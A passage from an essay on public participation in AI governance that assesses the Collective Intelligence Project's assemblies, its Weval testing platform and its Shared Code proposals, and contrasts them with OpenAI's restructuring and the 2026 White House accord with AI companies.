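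The government was already under pressure to act against scams, so parliament might have passed a similar law without the assembly. Still, the law made a public recommendation enforceable against some of the world's largest technology companies. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million, about $33,000, for failing to disclose required information about advertisers. Meta can easily afford the fine, and the law covers advertising rather than the training of AI models. But it lets officials penalize companies that don't comply, and no AI developer has given an assembly that power.

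CIP has meanwhile turned to testing models, which doesn't need a developer's permission. On its platform Weval, anyone can write questions and describe what a good answer should contain, and the software runs the questions on many models and compares the results. A farmers' group or a disability charity can use it to check the products its members use. Weval falls outside the Democracy Levels because its users don't make a collective decision. A bad result can still give people leverage if a newspaper publishes it or a government refuses to buy the model. Without such pressure, a developer can ignore the test, and may reasonably do so if the language model that marks the answers is unreliable.

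### The company CIP meant to build

CIP's remedy was to change the companies themselves as well as the opinions they hear. Siddarth and colleagues had named the "CI Corporation", which would cap investors' returns, as their first pilot.

In its whitepaper, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) allowed 18 months for getting new structures into use. That period ended in the summer of 2024 without a working CI Corporation. CIP's website lists its assemblies, its roadmap and the Global Dialogues among its work, but not the company model. Founding a company that can compete in AI takes an enormous amount of money, and investors have little reason to accept a cap on their returns when rivals don't impose one.

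OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to keep a cap on investors' returns. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It dropped the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose. It had also planned to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business, but abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The parent kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Two elected officials, using existing laws on charities, thus won a bigger concession from OpenAI than any assembly has. This is evidence for Himmelreich's view that existing institutions can govern AI developers, at least where they have the legal power.

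CIP returned to the subject in October 2024 with *Shared Code*, an essay on how existing AI companies could share power. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, wrote it with Siddarth and Joal Stein of CIP. It doesn't mention the CI Corporation. In *Democratizing AI*, Schneider called the essay "one step further" than CIP's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, because its proposals would bring democracy into the companies themselves.

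Their proposals for employees draw on Germany, where workers elect some of the directors of large companies. They also suggest a council of experts and members of the public, which might hold a board seat and decide a company's most contentious questions. Juries of experts would judge how serious a model's test results were. To stop a company from drifting towards profit, a trust could own it permanently, as one now owns the clothing company Patagonia. Alternatively, an outside body could hold a "golden share", letting it block specific violations of the company's mission.

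A golden share or a binding council would reach Level 3 or higher within its remit, so these proposals come much closer to self-determination than the assemblies do. But the essay leaves open whether the council's decisions would bind the company, and it offers all the proposals as "starting points". Schneider, Siddarth and Stein acknowledge that investors are wary of trusts, that unprofitable AI companies can't easily buy out their shareholders, and that employees with valuable shares may care more about the share price than about the public.

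Some of the Collective Intelligence Project's examples are weaker than it suggests. It praises the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks for giving employees shares with ten times the usual votes, but by late 2024 Ginkgo had lost more than 95 percent of its value since going public. The voting rule may have had nothing to do with that, but Ginkgo is still an odd model of success. Visa, another example, began as a cooperative of banks and later sold itself to investors, the kind of change the project wants to prevent.

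No frontier developer has announced a public council or jury of this kind. The essay calls Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, a promising early step. But Anthropic created the trust before the essay appeared, and the public doesn't choose the trustees. Now that the company has listed its shares, the trust will have to resist the shareholder pressure that Schneider, Siddarth and Stein worried about.

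### Working with the companies

CIP says it takes no money from commercial partnerships, but its best-known projects needed developers' cooperation. Only Anthropic, for example, could have trained a version of Claude on the public's principles. This dependence gives CIP a reason to propose things that companies might accept. Huang, a CIP co-founder, has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose decisions CIP wants the public to influence.

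There is nothing improper about this, and Huang may do more for public input inside the company than she could outside it. CIP has also criticised its partners, for instance over gaps in Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy. But CIP often needs a company's goodwill to do its work, unlike a trade union or a regulator.

*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents CIP's plans for lasting public institutions as a deeper change than consultations run by laboratories. It also describes OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense as a step away from the democratic efforts the company had promised. Companies have mostly consulted the public about how chatbots should answer, and have kept decisions about customers, money and weapons for themselves.

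### Who decided in 2026

No assembly took part in the largest decisions about AI in 2026 either. Anthropic's executives dropped their promise to pause, and later delayed a model. OpenAI's executives stopped training and later restarted it. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which cut off users in Europe who have no vote in American elections.

The year's broadest agreement was the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside reviews, but no law makes them keep those promises. They hire the auditors and have no duty to ask the public what the auditors should look for. The accord therefore does not move any of their decisions to a higher level in the Democracy Levels framework.

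Himmelreich's argument helps supporters of the accord less than it seems to. They could say that the accord already has democratic authority because voters elected Trump, but Himmelreich wants existing institutions to become more democratic in how they carry out decisions, and Congress didn't pass the accord or give any agency the power to enforce it. If a company breaks its promise, a citizen has nobody to sue and no hearing to attend.

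The public had more power where the law already gave it a vote. The Democrats who won Congress in November can hold hearings and write laws on AI, though they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to enact them. Residents had already helped to stop some data centres, but a town council that rejects one has no say over the models a company trains elsewhere.
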